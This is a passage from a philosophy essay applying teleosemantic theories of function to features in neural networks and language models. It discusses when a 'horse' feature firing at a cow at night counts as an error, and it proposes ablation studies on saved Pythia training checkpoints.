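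It works well in a simple case. Suppose the captioning network learned from pictures with accurate captions, including many of cows at night. The feature improved the network's captions when it fired at horses and worsened them when it fired at cows. Training therefore kept the feature because it fired at horses, despite its firing at cows, so its function is to respond to horses, and its firing on the dark night is an error.

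If the training pictures included no cows at night, however, training favoured *horse* and *horse or cow on a dark night* equally. This is Fodor's objection to Dretske, with the captions in place of the teacher. And if the people who wrote the captions had made the same mistake as the network, training would have rewarded the network for firing at cows.

Petersen raises a further difficulty about language models. When a model writes that the earth is flat, we call it wrong, but it may have done very well by its own standard, predicting the next word, since people do write such things. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can be a means of predicting text, as representing the board is plausibly a means of predicting Othello moves. But the Othello moves are all legal, so a model can't do better by tracking anything but the rules. Ordinary writers make mistakes, so a model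 would predict their sentences about horses better by tracking what people say about horses than by tracking horses. Where writers are mostly right, it is hard to tell whether a model represents the world or what people say about it.

It is also unclear which training counts towards giving a feature its function. Harding notes that current models are trained first on large amounts of text and then in further stages with different aims, and that it's uncertain whether learning from examples in a prompt should count too. Developers also abandon less successful models, which is a sort of selection among whole networks. A feature might acquire one function from predicting text and another when people reward the model for telling the truth.

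The reader who proposed the torch test rejects any appeal to functions, arguing that people can be right or wrong about whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet, though neither has mattered to anyone's survival. A teleosemanticist can reply that a general capacity for learning has a function, and that particular concepts get their functions from it. This reply is reasonable for people, but for a network it brings back the question of what the training rewarded.

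Researchers can at least investigate that question in the Pythia models, because copies were saved at many stages of training, whereas nobody can observe the frog's ancestors catching flies. A researcher could ablate the horse feature in each copy and measure how much worse the predictions became for horses, for cows at night and for plywood cut-outs. If the feature had only ever improved predictions about horses, that would be good evidence that its activation in response to the cow was an error.
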